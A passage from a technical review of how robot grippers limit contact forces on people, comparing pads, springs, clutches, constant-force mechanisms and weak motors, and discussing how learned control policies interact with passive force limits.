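The formulas treat tissue as a linear spring. With the two-line curve that Behrens and Zimmermann found for the back of the hand, the unpadded impacts on a free hand would peak at about 61 and 147 N instead of 99 and 198 N. In the linear formula, doubling the speed doubles the peak force, but the force on a fingertip that stiffens exponentially, as in the tapping experiments, would rise almost fourfold. Pads also stiffen before they are completely flat, so it is safer to measure a real pad's force at each depth and use the area under the force-depth curve as the energy it absorbs.

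These calculations also leave out damping. The Hunt–Crossley model, one of those that Caneschi and colleagues tested against measured collisions, adds a force that depends on the speed of compression. If two bodies rebound at half their original speed, the force in this model at a given depth can be up to 75% higher during a fast compression than at rest. Damping also removes energy, which reduces the depth, so it can raise or lower the peak force. At the least, the stiffness in the formula should come from tests at impact speed, because tissue is stiffer when compressed quickly.

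Another assumption is that no arm pushes from behind. Svarny and colleagues estimated the mass behind each impact from the force recording and the speed. For the UR10e, they got up to 60 kg in some slow collisions, although the arm's calculated effective mass was only 12.5 kg. They suggest that the arm's dynamics and its controller also affect the collision. A motor that keeps pushing during the impact would raise the estimated mass.

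The capping spring does not limit the force when the arm lowers the whole gripper onto a hand lying on a table, because that force passes along the finger, usually at a right angle to the spring. Testers following COVR's protocol therefore include the arm's contribution. Robotiq tested its Hand-E gripper without an arm to keep the results independent of the robot model, so they cover only the squeeze between the jaws.

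The formulas do not calculate pressure, so they can miss the danger of a sharp edge, which can injure someone even at a force below the limit. The danger is greater where two edges slide past each other like scissors. Mewes and Mauser cite research in which just 50 N at such a point could injure a hand or arm, and they call for covered edges or safety distances. Even without preload, the 3.5 N per millimeter spring exerts more than 50 N on anything thicker than about 14 mm.

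## Choosing the mechanical parts that limit force

A designer can limit a gripper's sustained squeeze with a slip clutch, a breakaway joint, a constant-force mechanism, a spring with an end stop, or a motor too weak to exceed the limit. Soft pads and flexible fingers reduce pressure and impact force but don't limit a sustained squeeze, so most grippers that work near people need one part to limit the squeeze and another to soften the impact. Researchers have built many such parts but tested them mostly on objects, and few have measured the force on a person.

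### Soft pads

A thin pad is soft only under light loads. Biagiotti, Tiezzi and colleagues (2005), in *Modelling and Controlling the Compliance of a Robotic Hand with Soft Finger-pads*, covered rigid, rounded fingertips with 1.5 to 6 mm of silicone rubber and pressed them against a flat plate. They tried two rubbers. For 3 mm of the softer one, the stiffness in newtons per millimeter followed

k = 6.963 × e^(0.097F)

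where F is the force in newtons. This gives 7 N per millimeter at first touch, 18 at 10 N and 128 at 30 N. Above about 25 N, the pad is stiffer than the 75 N per millimeter that ISO/TS 15066 assigns to the hand, so most of any further compression occurs in the hand.

The formula also implies that the pad can compress by less than 1.5 mm and absorb at most about 15 millijoules, which is enough for a slow jaw. A 4 kg jaw that closes on a trapped hand at 50 mm per second has 5 millijoules of kinetic energy, and the pad would lower the peak force from 27 to about 11 N. At 500 mm per second the jaw has 100 times as much energy, and the pad would lower the 274 N peak force by only a few newtons.

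Pads usually improve the grip, because rubber has high friction and a pad touches the object over a larger area, but they also make the grip less precise. At a grip force of 10 N, the same pad has a sideways stiffness of only about 0.5 N per millimeter, so a sideways load of 1 N shifts the contact by almost 2 mm. Biagiotti and colleagues propose squeezing harder when a task needs a stiffer grip, since the pad stiffens under load. This is a poor choice near people, because it increases the contact force.

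A pad can also carry a pressure sensor that stops the robot. In the fixed tests that Svarny and colleagues ran on the UR10e, the pad alone lowered the peak force by about 6%. When the sensor triggered an emergency stop, the reduction was 56%, so most of that protection was active. With a milder stop, the reduction was only 10%.

### Flexible fingers and wrists

If a gripper's finger bends easily, its tip can stop against a hand while the rest of the gripper is still moving. This lowers the effective mass in the first few milliseconds of an impact. The effect ends when the finger has bent as far as it can.

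*An Adaptive Actuation Mechanism for Anthropomorphic Robot Hands* (Kontoudis, Liarokapis and colleagues, 2019) describes fingers whose bending joints are thin sections of urethane rubber. One-piece joints like these have no play and no rubbing surfaces to wear out, but their stiffness is a compromise. Kontoudis and colleagues wanted stiff bending joints because these transmit force to the object, and they added a separate spring at the base of the finger for sideways motion. A spring that is too soft lets the finger sag under its own weight and makes steady contact hard to keep, while one that is too stiff prevents sideways motion.

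A flexible wrist helps limit the force when the arm lowers the whole gripper onto a hand lying on a table, a case that springs in the fingers do not cover. It does not limit the force of a squeeze between the jaws. Suppose the wrist has a stiffness of 5 N per millimeter and 20 mm of travel. An arm descending at 250 mm per second uses up this travel in 80 ms, when the force reaches 100 N, so it has to stop before then.

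*A Variable Stiffness End-of-Arm Mechanism for Safe Operation in Industrial Environments* (Jujjavarapu and Esfahani, 2022) describes a wrist that uses permanent magnets as springs. Moving the magnets changes the stiffness, and a calibrated model of the magnetic force lets the robot detect collisions. Such a wrist yields passively, but its controller sets the stiffness, so a safety calculation should use the stiffest setting the controller can select.

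### Springs between the motor and the finger

A spring in the drive reduces the force of an impact because it briefly isolates the finger from the motor's inertia. Combined with an end stop, as in the earlier example, the spring can also limit grip force.

*Robust Anthropomorphic Robotic Manipulation through Biomimetic Distributed Compliance* (Junge and Hughes, 2024) describes the ADAPT Hand, which is designed to yield about as much as a relaxed human hand. Twelve motors move its 20 joints. A 3 mm silicone skin covers the fingers, and a spring in series with the tendon that bends each knuckle lets the whole finger give way. A version without the spring was about 30 times stiffer, and a hard plastic skin was 10 to 40 times stiffer than the silicone.

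Junge and Hughes compared the soft and rigid fingers on the same tasks. In one, a fingertip slid along a plate that they shifted and tilted between trials, and the spread in the maximum force was 2.4 times smaller with the spring. In another, the hand turned a knob. The soft fingers needed only three programmed positions, but the same positions produced forces high enough to damage the rigid version.

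The spring made the force more predictable but did not cap it. The force rose almost in proportion to how far the motor's target lay beyond the point of contact. The soft hand also struggled with strong pinches and pressing buttons, and it failed to pick up a heavy phone. Junge and Hughes had a robot arm push a force sensor against a relaxed human hand so they could copy the hand's stiffness, but they did not measure how hard the ADAPT Hand presses on a person.

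Magnets can replace the steel spring. In a gripper from the University at Buffalo, each finger's magnetic base floats between two magnets that repel it. *A Robot Gripper with Variable Stiffness Actuation for Enhancing Collision Safety* (2020) describes these magnets as preloaded, nonlinear springs. Changing the air gaps sets both the position and the stiffness of the finger. The university's *A robot with a firm yet gentle grasp* (2019) shows a stick of spaghetti staying intact between the fingers as they hit a fixed object.

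According to Motion Design Magazine (2020), the gripper detected the outside force and moved its magnets to soften the grip, so passive compliance alone did not keep the spaghetti intact. The test does not show how much the give of the magnets and the active response each contributed. It also measured whether a held object survived, so the benefit to people is only a suggestion.

### Constant-force mechanisms

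In *Origami-Inspired Soft Gripper with Tunable Constant Force Output*, Ni, Xu and colleagues (2025) made constant-force mechanisms from folding panels that buckle under load. They built modules 32.5 mm tall and compressed them in a testing machine. Two modules of flexible plastic pushed back with about 15 and 20 N, and a silicone one with about 1.1 N. The force stayed nearly level from about 3 to 20 mm of compression, then began to rise once the folded surfaces met.

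With a friction coefficient of 0.5, a force of 15 N can hold about 1.5 kg, while 1.1 N can hold only about 110 grams. In demonstrations, the plastic version held a wood block, an egg and a tape measure, and the silicone version held a piece of chocolate and a balloon. A rigid gripper without precise force control crushed a fragile object that the soft one held safely. *Adaptive and Multi-object Grasping via Deformable Origami Modules* uses the same property to hold several objects at once, since each module maintains its own force.

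These forces are far below the 140 N limit, but Ni and colleagues tested only objects. They also compressed the modules at 2.5 mm per minute, while a jaw that closes at 50 mm per second moves 1,200 times as fast. Plastics and rubbers usually resist more when compressed quickly. A gripper with such a module also needs an end stop, so that a strong motor cannot fold the module flat.

### Slip clutches and breakaway joints

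Friction holds the two halves of a slip clutch together. A spring presses one plate against another, and the plates turn as one until the torque exceeds what friction can carry. Then they slide, and the motor turns without pressing any harder. For a single pair of surfaces, the slip torque is

torque = friction coefficient × spring force × mean radius of the plates

With a friction coefficient of 0.3, a spring force of 200 N and a mean radius of 20 mm, the clutch slips at 1.2 newton-meters. If it drives the jaw through a pinion (a small gear) with a radius of 12 mm, the jaw can push with at most 100 N. The friction coefficient is the weak point because dirt or corrosion can raise it. At 0.45, the cap rises to 150 N, which is above the limit for a trapped hand. Friction at rest is also usually higher than sliding friction, so the force peaks just before the first slip.

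On a hinged finger, a clutch limits torque, so the force on a trapped hand depends on its distance from the hinge. A clutch that allows 100 N at 80 mm from the hinge allows 200 N at 40 mm. The designer has to set the clutch for the closest point to the hinge that a hand can reach, or cover that area. The clutch should also sit between any worm gear or screw drive and the jaw. These transmissions can hold their position without power, so if the clutch comes before them, the jaw may stay shut on the hand after the motor stops.

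When a clutch slips, the gripper keeps pressing with nearly the full slip force until the motor stops or reverses. A breakaway joint comes apart instead, so the force drops and a trapped person can get free. The gripper may then drop what it is holding, and someone usually has to reassemble the joint by hand.

Giannaccini, in *Safe and effective physical human-robot interaction*, built a breakaway device that acts as a mechanical fuse for a robot arm meant to help people at home. The arm is rigid in normal use, but in a collision the device disconnects the moving link from its motor. The torque threshold for disconnection can be adjusted during operation. Giannaccini's mathematical model predicted that this threshold would rise exponentially with the setting, but the measurements fit a quadratic curve better and differed most from the model at high thresholds. A designer should therefore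 calibrate such a device by experiment, especially near the top of its range.

The thesis's summary reports successful tests of the release and the adjustment, but only suggests the benefit to people. The adjustment also weakens the guarantee, because if software can raise the threshold, the passive limit is the highest threshold the mechanism allows, whatever value the software normally selects.

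### Small backdrivable motors

The simplest way to cap contact force is to use a motor that cannot push harder than the limit. A motor's stall torque, the most it can produce at standstill, is proportional to the supply voltage divided by the resistance of its windings. A current limit in the software can lower the torque further, but if the software fails, only the voltage and resistance limit it. The calculation should assume a cold motor, because copper has about a fifth less resistance at 20 °C than at 80 °C, so the motor can push harder before it warms up.

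A gripper's maximum force depends on the gearing as much as on the motor. Suppose a motor has a stall torque of 0.05 newton-meters and drives the jaw through a 10:1 gearbox and a pinion with a radius of 10 mm. Ignoring friction, the jaw can push with 50 N. A 100:1 gearbox raises this to 500 N.

The gearbox also multiplies the motor's rotational inertia by the square of the gear ratio. The result is called reflected inertia, and it resists motion at the output. With a rotor inertia of 10 gram-square-centimeters, the motor adds 1 kg to the jaw's effective mass at 10:1 and 100 kg at 100:1. If this were the only moving mass, a jaw that closed on a trapped hand at 50 mm per second would produce a peak force of about 14 N at 10:1 and 137 N at 100:1. Low gearing therefore reduces both the impact force and the squeezing force. It also keeps friction low enough that a person can push the jaws open.

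A backdrivable gripper has to keep its motor powered to hold an object. This heats the motor, and a power failure lets the object fall. A brake would prevent the fall, but it would also stop a person from pulling a trapped hand free.

Some actuators are inherently weak. In *A Sensorless, Inherently Compliant Anthropomorphic Musculoskeletal Hand Driven by Electrohydraulic Actuators*, Sonoda, Hinchet and colleagues (2026) drove the tendons of a robot hand with oil-filled plastic pouches, which contract when a high voltage pulls their electrodes together. A stack of two pouches pulls with about 25 N at the start of its stroke but only 2 N after contracting by 6 mm. A pulley doubles the tendon's travel and halves its force. At 5.5 kilovolts, the index fingertip pushed with 0.53 N and the thumb with 0.26 N, well below the peak force of a light finger tap.

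Sonoda and colleagues threw a tennis ball at the fingers while the voltage held them bent. The fingers gave way and then returned to their position, while a conventional motor-driven hand hardly moved under the same blow. In another test, someone pulled an object out of the hand's grip without damaging the mechanism. These tests showed how far the fingers yielded but did not show how much force they exerted, and the hand's suitability for work near people is again only a suggestion.

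Limiting force this way makes the fingers much weaker. The heaviest object in the demonstrations was a 107-gram soft toy, and the fingers bent by only about 30° instead of the intended 90°. The force limit also depends on the supply voltage, which Sonoda and colleagues raised to 6 kilovolts for one experiment. A safety calculation would therefore have to use the highest voltage the amplifier can deliver.

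### Comparing the costs

| Part | What it can bound | Cost in grip | Cost in precision | Wear | Reset after an overload |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Soft pad | Pressure; peak force of light impacts | Usually none, since friction improves | Object shifts under sideways load | Rubber tears, hardens or stays flattened | None, unless torn |
| Flexible finger or wrist | Impact force, until travel runs out | Weaker push in the soft direction | Finger or gripper moves under load | Rubber joints fatigue | Springs back |
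| Spring between motor and finger | Impact force; also the squeeze, with an end stop and all force through the spring | Weak on thin objects | Finger position depends on load | Metal springs last; elastic cords stretch | Springs back |
| Constant-force mechanism | Squeeze, within its travel | Same modest force on every object | Finger can drift while the force stays level | Folds and thin sections fatigue | Springs back |
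| Slip clutch | Squeeze | No more than the slip force | Motor position no longer matches the jaw after a slip | Friction surfaces wear or stick | Find the jaw's position again |
| Breakaway joint | Squeeze; the force then drops | Object may fall | Little until it releases | Catches wear | Usually by hand |
| Small backdrivable motor | Squeeze; also impact force, if gearing is low | Weak, and lost without power | Little, with a good position sensor | Little in the gears, but the motor heats up | None |

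A designer can start with the weight of the parts. If the heaviest part weighs 2 kg and the friction coefficient is 0.5, holding it still takes about 20 N. Tripling this for fast movements gives 60 N. A clutch or motor that stops at 80 N leaves margin for the task and stays well below the 140 N force limit. To meet the pressure limit for the back of the hand as well, the 80 N must be spread over at least 0.42 square centimeters, or more if the jaws have edges, so this gripper would also need broad, rounded fingertips or pads.

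If the same gripper has to lift 10 kg, the calculation gives 300 N, so any cap below 140 N is too low. The designer then needs better friction, a fingertip shape that supports the object from below, or a layout that keeps hands away from the jaws.

### How an underactuated finger divides its force

An underactuated finger can wrap around an object without help from a controller. *Kinetic and Dimensional Optimization for a Tendon-driven Gripper* (Ciocarlie, Hicks and Stanford, 2013) describes a typical design, in which one tendon drives two fingers with two links each. The outer links stay parallel as the gripper closes, which suits a fingertip grasp. If an object stops the inner links first, the outer links curl around it. The statics of a single finger show how much force this wrapping involves.

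The finger has an inner link of length L1, which turns about a base joint, and an outer link, which turns about a middle joint. A tendon with tension T runs over a pulley of radius r1 at the base joint and one of radius r2 at the middle joint, and ends on the outer link. As in *Designing Underactuated Graspers with Dynamically Variable Geometry* (2022), the torque at each joint is the tension times the pulley radius, and the springs that open the finger are weak enough to ignore. The object pushes on the inner link with a force f1 at a distance d1 from the base joint, and on the outer link with a force f2 at a distance d2 from the middle joint. Both forces are perpendicular to their links, and friction is ignored.

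The outer link is at rest, so the torques about the middle joint must balance:

r2 × T = f2 × d2

which gives

f2 = r2 × T/d2

For the whole finger, the torques about the base joint must balance too. The force f2 acts there with a longer lever arm. If the middle joint is bent by an angle θ, this lever arm is d2 + L1 × cos θ, so

r1 × T = f1 × d1 + f2 × (d2 + L1 × cos θ)

and therefore

f1 = (r1 × T − f2 × (d2 + L1 × cos θ))/d1

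If T = 50 N, r1 = 10 mm, r2 = 6 mm, d1 = 25 mm, d2 = 15 mm and L1 = 50 mm, the outer link presses with 20 N at any angle. When the middle joint is bent at a right angle, cos θ is zero and the inner link presses with 8 N.

If the finger is straight, cos θ is 1 and the formula gives f1 = −32 N. A negative force would mean the object pulls on the inner link, which an ordinary contact cannot do. The inner link therefore lifts away from the object while the outer link keeps curling. With these dimensions, the inner link stays in contact only if the middle joint is bent more than about 78°.

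In *Design and stability analysis of an underactuated hand with passively rotating fingers*, Plancoulaine, Guegan and colleagues (2026) apply the same test to a more complex finger. A grasp is stable under this test only if no contact force is negative. When a grasp fails the test, the finger can push the object out of the hand. Krut and Bégoc say that industry rarely uses underactuated grippers partly because of this ejection and partly because simple grippers already suit most jobs. A transmission that the object cannot drive backward prevents ejection, but it also prevents a person from pushing the finger open.

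Every force in these equations is proportional to the tendon tension T. Doubling T to 100 N doubles the two contact forces to 40 and 16 N but leaves the critical angle at 78°. Underactuation therefore distributes the force but limits it only if something else, such as a clutch, a weak motor or a spring with an end stop, limits T. Limiting the motor's position limits T only if a spring links position to tension. In *Torque control of underactuated tendon-driven fingers*, Abdallah and Wampler (2011) recommend controlling tension because the tendon tensions in such fingers fully determine the joint torques, whereas the tendon positions do not fully determine the joint positions.

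Even with a firm cap on T, the contact force depends on where the object touches the finger. Because f2 has d2 in the denominator, the force increases as the contact gets closer to the middle joint. At 5 mm from the joint, the outer link presses with 60 N instead of 20 N. Keeping the force there below 140 N would limit the tension to about 117 N. A fingertip caught in the crease of the joint could be even closer, so the designer should cover the joint or fill the crease with soft material.

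Sharing one motor among several fingers creates a similar problem. In Plancoulaine and colleagues' hand, a slider pushes on three springs, one for each finger. If something blocks a finger, its spring compresses while the other two fingers keep moving. *Quasi-static analysis of passive stability in a novel underactuated multi-finger hand* (2026) gives a total driving force of 50 N and a spring stiffness of 5 N per millimeter for a hand of this type. If all three fingers meet equal resistance, each gets about 17 N. If one finger meets a person's hand and the other two move freely, the slider can travel another 10 mm, until the blocked finger's spring carries almost the whole 50 N. A safety calculation should therefore assume that any one finger can receive the full driving force.

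One gripper designed to hold a person's forearm has four underactuated fingers, each with a compression spring in place of one rigid link. The gripper uses angle sensors in the finger joints to calculate the length of each spring and then the forces on the arm. In a test, a volunteer placed a forearm in the gripper and pushed sideways with up to 10 N, then twisted with up to 1 N·m, while a force-sensing robot arm provided reference readings. The calculated values followed the reference closely but often overshot at the peaks, probably because the model left out friction.

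When the volunteer pulled the arm out of the gripper, the calculated force was far too low because the fingers opened while their springs barely changed length. That opening was still good for safety, because it let the person get free. The experiment measured forces between a gripper and a person, but the reference sensor was in the robot arm and could register only the net push or twist. These tests therefore did not check the squeezing force against the 140 N limit.

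### How passive parts fail

If a worn clutch slips too early, the gripper drops objects and someone will soon notice. A jammed clutch is much more dangerous because it no longer limits force, yet the gripper works normally until it closes on a hand. Corrosion, dirt or an overtightened spring can jam a clutch, and plates that have not slipped for months may stick together. Since normal work never makes the clutch slip, someone has to test it regularly by closing the jaws on a force gauge at full motor power. The same test reveals whether someone has installed a stronger motor.

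Rubber can harden with age, tear, or stay flattened after long compression. A hardened pad is stiffer and a flattened one has less travel, so both allow higher impact forces while still looking intact. The pads in Svarny and colleagues' tests hold air at 600 pascals above atmospheric pressure, and the robot stops if a leak in the hull lowers that pressure. The manufacturer guarantees a lifetime of ten years. The pads' stiffness still needs occasional measurement, because a leak test does not detect hardening of the soft support structure.

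Laboratory tests rarely last long enough to show such ageing. The ADAPT Hand completed 845 grasps in over 16 hours without repairs, and the only visible damage was wear and dirt on the silicone fingertips. A factory gripper that closes every ten seconds makes as many grasps in less than two and a half hours. In a review of soft robotic hands, Ma (2025) mentions textile bellows rated for millions of cycles. At one grasp every ten seconds, a gripper reaches a million cycles in about 116 days of continuous work.

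Tendons stretch and their anchors slip, which leaves slack. The motor can then speed up before the tendon tightens, and its momentum jerks the tendon with a force that can briefly exceed the stall force. In Sonoda and colleagues' hand, elastic return cords straighten the fingers, but they are prone to fatigue and gradual stretching. A weak cord may not open the finger fully, so the hand could keep hold of an object after the motor stops pulling. Sonoda and colleagues plan to replace the cords with metal springs.

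A spring that is working properly can also cause harm, because it stores energy. In *A Variable Stiffness Gripper with Antagonistic Magnetic Springs for Enhancing Manipulation*, Memar and Esfahani (2018) deliberately used this energy to hammer nails, adjusting the stiffness of a gripper with magnetic springs to hit as hard as possible. A gripper can deliver a similar blow by accident if a trapped hand or an object slips out from between its jaws.

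The capping spring from the earlier example, with a stiffness of 3.5 N per millimeter, stores 2.8 joules when a 40 mm hand compresses it fully. If the hand slips out and the spring drives a 200-gram finger back through the 40 mm, the finger reaches about 5.3 meters per second. The impact formula gives a force of about 560 N if the finger then hits a free hand, twice the limit for a brief contact. A constant-force mechanism set to 140 N stores twice as much energy over the same distance. The gripper therefore needs either a damper that slows the spring's return without resisting its compression, or jaws that open too little for anything to compress the spring that far.

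## Running a learned policy on top of a passive limit

Researchers have trained robots to keep their contact forces to around 10 N, far below the 140 N limit for a trapped hand. These results come from trials, so they do not show how the robots would behave in untested situations. A passive limit works in those situations too, as long as the force passes through it. It makes sense to use both, with a mechanical part that caps the force and a policy that adjusts it below that cap.

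### The case for a passive layer

Retraining a policy changes its weights (the numbers a network learns in training) and can change every command it sends, but it does not change the spring that sets the force at which a slip clutch slips. If the clutch slips at 80 N, a trapped hand bears about 80 N however well engineers trained the policy, even if they left hands out of the training data. A force test of the clutch therefore remains valid when the policy changes, while trials of the old policy are weak evidence about the new one.

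The clutch also works if the robot fails to detect the person. A camera can miss a finger behind a workpiece, and a force sensor can break or sit in the wrong place. The clutch responds directly to the contact force, so the policy doesn't have to compute new targets first.

A passive limit also improves security. An intruder who takes over the robot's software can raise a force limit stored there, but changing the clutch requires physical access to the gripper. Sárosi (2025), in *Safety Engineering for Humanoid Robots in Everyday Life*, reviewed 121 studies and found that most dealt with physical safety, while cybersecurity received less attention. A mechanical limit is relevant to both because it restricts how much harm a compromised controller can do through the gripper.

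An inspector can check a clutch's force limit with a force gauge in a few minutes, but nobody can determine a learned policy's maximum contact force from the weights of its neural network.

All of this applies only to the force that passes through the clutch, not to impacts or sharp edges.

### The case for learned and sensed limits

A passive limit is usually the same for every task. Lu, Feng and colleagues point out in *GentleHumanoid* (2025) that a robot should yield easily when it hugs someone but give firm support when it helps a person stand up. A learned policy can switch between the two from moment to moment. It can also use far less force than the limit allows, which matters because a squeeze well below 140 N can still hurt.

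Safety-rated sensing is another alternative. Engineers design it so that a single fault cannot disable it unnoticed, for example by using two sensors and stopping the robot if they disagree. It can cut the motor's torque when the measured force gets too high, so the gripper can stay as stiff as the task needs.

That stiffness shortens the time available for a response. Suppose the function triggers at 80 N and the force must stay below 140 N. The time available is then

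time = 60 N/(stiffness × closing speed)

For the jaw from the earlier examples, which closes at 50 mm per second with a servo stiffness of 10 N per millimeter, this gives 120 ms to detect the contact and stop the motor. With a much stiffer drive, only the tissue would yield, and at the 75 N per millimeter that ISO/TS 15066 gives for the hand, the time would fall to 16 ms. A spring of 3.5 N per millimeter behind the finger would extend it to about a third of a second, so passive compliance helps a sensed limit work.

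The objection about stiffness applies mainly to springs. A clutch stays stiff until it slips, and a weak motor does not make the finger softer. The better argument for sensing is that it can change the limit. A gripper might use 200 N while a scanner detects nobody nearby and 80 N once someone approaches, but an ordinary clutch would limit it to 80 N at all times. Proximity sensors can also stop a robot before it touches anyone, which no clutch or spring can do.

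### Teaching a policy to yield

Lu and colleagues trained their policy in simulation for the Unitree G1, a humanoid robot. The policy sends position targets to the robot's joints 50 times a second. During training, it earned rewards for making the simulated robot move like a simple model of a compliant arm. In the model, virtual springs and dampers pull the shoulders, elbows and hands toward the positions of a recorded human movement. Other springs imitate contact. Some hold part of the arm at the point where it first touched something, as if it were pressing on a person. Others pull it toward a different posture, as if a person were moving the arm.

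In such a model, the pull toward the target grows as the arm falls further behind it. To limit this pull, Lu and colleagues scaled it down whenever it exceeded a threshold. They varied the threshold between 5 and 15 N during training and gave its current value to the policy as an input, so a user can set the threshold for each task. They also penalized contact forces more than 10 N above the threshold.

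On the real robot, the researchers pushed on the wrist with a handheld force gauge. With the threshold at 10 N, the arm yielded at about that force in different postures. Moving the arm took a peak of about 25 N under a policy trained without any contact forces, and 51 N under one trained to withstand forces of up to 30 N. The robot also hugged a mannequin fitted with pressure-sensing pads. With the threshold at 10 N, the forces stayed bounded even when the mannequin stood slightly out of place, while the comparison policies pressed harder and less predictably or failed to complete the hug. With the threshold at 5 N, the robot held a balloon without damaging it. The other policies squeezed the balloon until the robot lost its balance.

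The real robot occasionally exceeded its threshold by 1 to 3 N, which Lu and colleagues attribute to differences between simulation and reality. The threshold also applies separately to each part of the arm, so the total force of a hug can be several times the threshold.

The robot also shook hands with a person at a threshold of 5 N. Lu and colleagues present this as a demonstration, and their force measurements on the robot come from the gauge and the mannequin. Their model treats each hand as a single point, so the 5 N threshold applies to how hard the arm pushes or pulls the person's hand, not how hard the robot's fingers close around it.

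In *Residual Compliant Policy* (Jiang, Cai and colleagues, 2026), an admittance controller makes the arm yield, while the policy chooses the position target and whether the controller's simulated spring is stiff or soft. To teach the policy, an operator steered a Franka FR3 arm with a device that let them feel the contact force. A simulation running alongside showed the gap between the commanded and actual positions, which indicates how hard the arm is pushing. The operator pressed a button to switch the spring between stiff and soft.

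Jiang and colleagues started with seven demonstrations across three tasks, in which the arm used a pusher to tip over small boxes and cubes. They varied these demonstrations in simulation to produce 40 to 150 examples per task and trained a base policy on them. They then used reinforcement learning (training by trial, error and reward) to create a second policy that makes small corrections to the target position. The reward penalized contact forces above a soft ceiling, which they set below the level that triggers the robot's separate force stop. Below the ceiling, the policy could press harder if that helped.

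Jiang and colleagues ran 520 trials on the real robot, 130 for each of four policies. The corrected policy succeeded in all 130 of its trials, and the base policy in 124. Forty trials per policy were deliberately difficult, with objects in unfamiliar positions, heavier and more slippery objects, or a shove during the task. In the cube task, the corrections lowered the average peak force from 10.0 to 8.5 N. Individual peaks can be much higher than the average, and those matter most for safety. The objects weighed between 100 and 201 grams, and the researchers did not test the robot on people.

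A policy that adjusted its stiffness continuously succeeded in 33 of the 40 difficult trials, and the base policy, which had two stiffness settings, succeeded in 35. This difference is too small to show that two settings are better, but it does show that continuous adjustment was not essential for these tasks. The policy could control the force by moving its target while staying at one soft setting. It could do the same with a steel spring, but it could not make the spring stiffer for tasks that required precision.

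### A threshold in trials and a bound on every command

Lu and colleagues' measurements for the 10 N threshold in GentleHumanoid cover only the commands that their policy sent in their trials, whereas a clutch's 80 N rating covers any command that reaches the motor.

The formula in GentleHumanoid scales the force down to the threshold every time, but it acts on the model that the policy imitates in training. On the real robot, the network outputs joint positions, and the servos convert them into torque in the usual way. If the network sends a target several centimeters inside a person's body, the formula does not prevent the servos from pushing toward it.

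More trials strengthen the statistical evidence, but slowly. If a policy stays below a force limit in n independent trials, its violation rate could still be as high as roughly 3/n, at 95% confidence. After 130 clean trials, that is about 2.3%. For a gripper that closes every ten seconds, or 8,640 times a day, this would mean about 200 violations daily. Showing that the rate is below one in a million would take about three million clean trials, or almost a year of continuous work at that pace, and the trials would have to start over after any change to the policy.

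Even this calculation holds only if the trials resemble later use. *Safe Learning for Contact-Rich Robot Tasks* (Zhang, Dai and colleagues, 2025) notes a shortage of detailed data on failed and nearly failed contacts. A hand caught between a jaw and a workpiece is one such contact, and it may be absent from both the training data and the trials.

Kim and colleagues sort safety methods by whether they act on the plan, the policy's choice of actions or the execution. GentleHumanoid and the corrections in Residual Compliant Policy mainly shape the choice of actions, and the separate force stop acts during execution. Kim and colleagues find limited safety evidence for methods that act on the choice of actions. They also warn against treating task success or general robustness as proof of safety. By that standard, the 130 successful trials show that a policy can tip over boxes, while the force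 measurements provide some direct, empirical evidence about contact.

Zhang and colleagues separate safety during learning from safety during use. Residual Compliant Policy reduces the danger during learning by doing its trial and error in simulation. For safety during use, the survey recommends limits on the force's size, rate of increase and duration, and mechanisms that enforce hard limits while the robot is running. Software filters can enforce these limits by changing a policy's command just enough to keep the predicted force within bounds.

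Proving that such a filter always works is difficult once the robot touches something. As Zhang and colleagues explain, the equations of motion change abruptly when a robot goes from free movement to contact, or from sticking to sliding. A proof that holds before the change may fail after it. *SHIELD* (2025), a current example of such a filter, adds a safety layer to a learned walking controller on the Unitree G1. Its guarantees are probabilistic and based on a model learned from the robot's real movements. Its experiments concern obstacle avoidance, so they do not provide a limit on contact force.

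### How the policy and the hardware affect each other

A policy that receives only the motor's position can get the finger's position wrong when there is a spring between the motor and the finger. When a finger with a spring of 3.5 N per millimeter grips an object with 35 N, the motor has traveled 10 mm further than the finger. The motor reading would be the same if the finger had closed another 10 mm without touching anything. A slipped clutch causes the same kind of error.

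A second position sensor on the finger's side of the spring solves this problem. The difference between the two readings also gives the force. The policy needs this information during training as well as in use, or it will not learn to respond to it.

A policy may also push harder when a task stalls. If commanding a deeper target position usually moves a stuck object, training can reinforce that response, and the policy may repeat it when the obstacle is a hand. A clutch would hold the force at 80 N, but the policy could keep the motor running and squeeze the hand indefinitely. The controller should compare the motor and jaw positions and open the gripper if the clutch slips for more than, say, half a second. If this check fails, the hand stays trapped, but the clutch still limits the force.

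The policy could also come to use the maximum force as its normal grip. If it can only open or close the gripper, and nothing in its training discourages slipping the clutch, it can close fully on every object and let the clutch stop the motor. This would crush soft objects, wear out the clutch plates and make every accidental contact as forceful as the hardware allows. Jiang and colleagues' arrangement avoids a similar problem by penalizing force in training at a level below the separate stop. A designer with an 80 N clutch could likewise penalize any force above, say, 40 N, so that the clutch rarely slips.

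Changing the pads after training can make a policy fail even if the force limit still works. With rubber fingertips that have a friction coefficient of 1.2, the gripper must press with about 8 N to hold a 2 kg object. With vinyl fingertips, whose coefficient is 0.4, it needs about 25 N. A policy that learned to use 12 N on rubber would drop the object with vinyl. If the policy instead responds to slipping by squeezing harder, it will work closer to the force limit than it did in the original trials.

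The shape of the pads matters too. In *Robust In-Hand Manipulation via Priors in Reinforcement Learning and Mechanical Design*, Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026) made four silicone fingertips for a robot hand that rotates objects between its fingers. The tips differed only in surface curvature, yet the researchers simulated each shape and trained separate policies for it. They also chose the silicone's hardness carefully, because softer silicone forms larger contact patches, while harder silicone conforms less and provides less friction. It is sensible to treat any new pad as a change to the policy's task and to repeat at least some of the trials.

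Compliance also reduces the force that a policy's position errors add. A target that is 3 mm too deep adds 30 N with the servo from the earlier example, but only about 8 N with a spring of 3.5 N per millimeter in series. A policy that is slightly wrong can therefore still complete the task. Jiang and colleagues also note that an arm that is too soft cannot push hard enough to tip the cube.

Running one trained policy, unchanged, on a rigid and a compliant version of the same hand would show how much of the benefit comes from the hardware. Junge and Hughes compared soft and rigid fingers this way in their knob test, but with programmed positions instead of a learned policy. Chen and colleagues used learned policies but trained them separately for each fingertip. Neither experiment measured the force on a person, so the safety benefit is still inferred from tests on objects.

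### Testing the worst commands

To test a force limit that should hold for every command, the tester can replace the policy with a short script that sends commands directly to the gripper. The script uses the highest speed, force and stiffness settings that the interface accepts, including settings the policy has never used. The tester switches off all software limits except designated safety functions.

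1. Place the measuring instrument between the fully open jaws and command full closure at full speed. Record the initial peak and the force that remains.
2. Keep the closing command active for at least a minute, in case the force creeps up.
3. Start again with the jaws resting lightly on the instrument, and command full closure in a single step. This imitates a sudden jump between two of the policy's action chunks.
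4. Alternate between full opening and full closure, starting slowly and increasing the rate to the fastest that the interface accepts.
5. Stop sending commands while the jaws are closing, then repeat the test and cut the power instead. Check the force and whether a person could get free.
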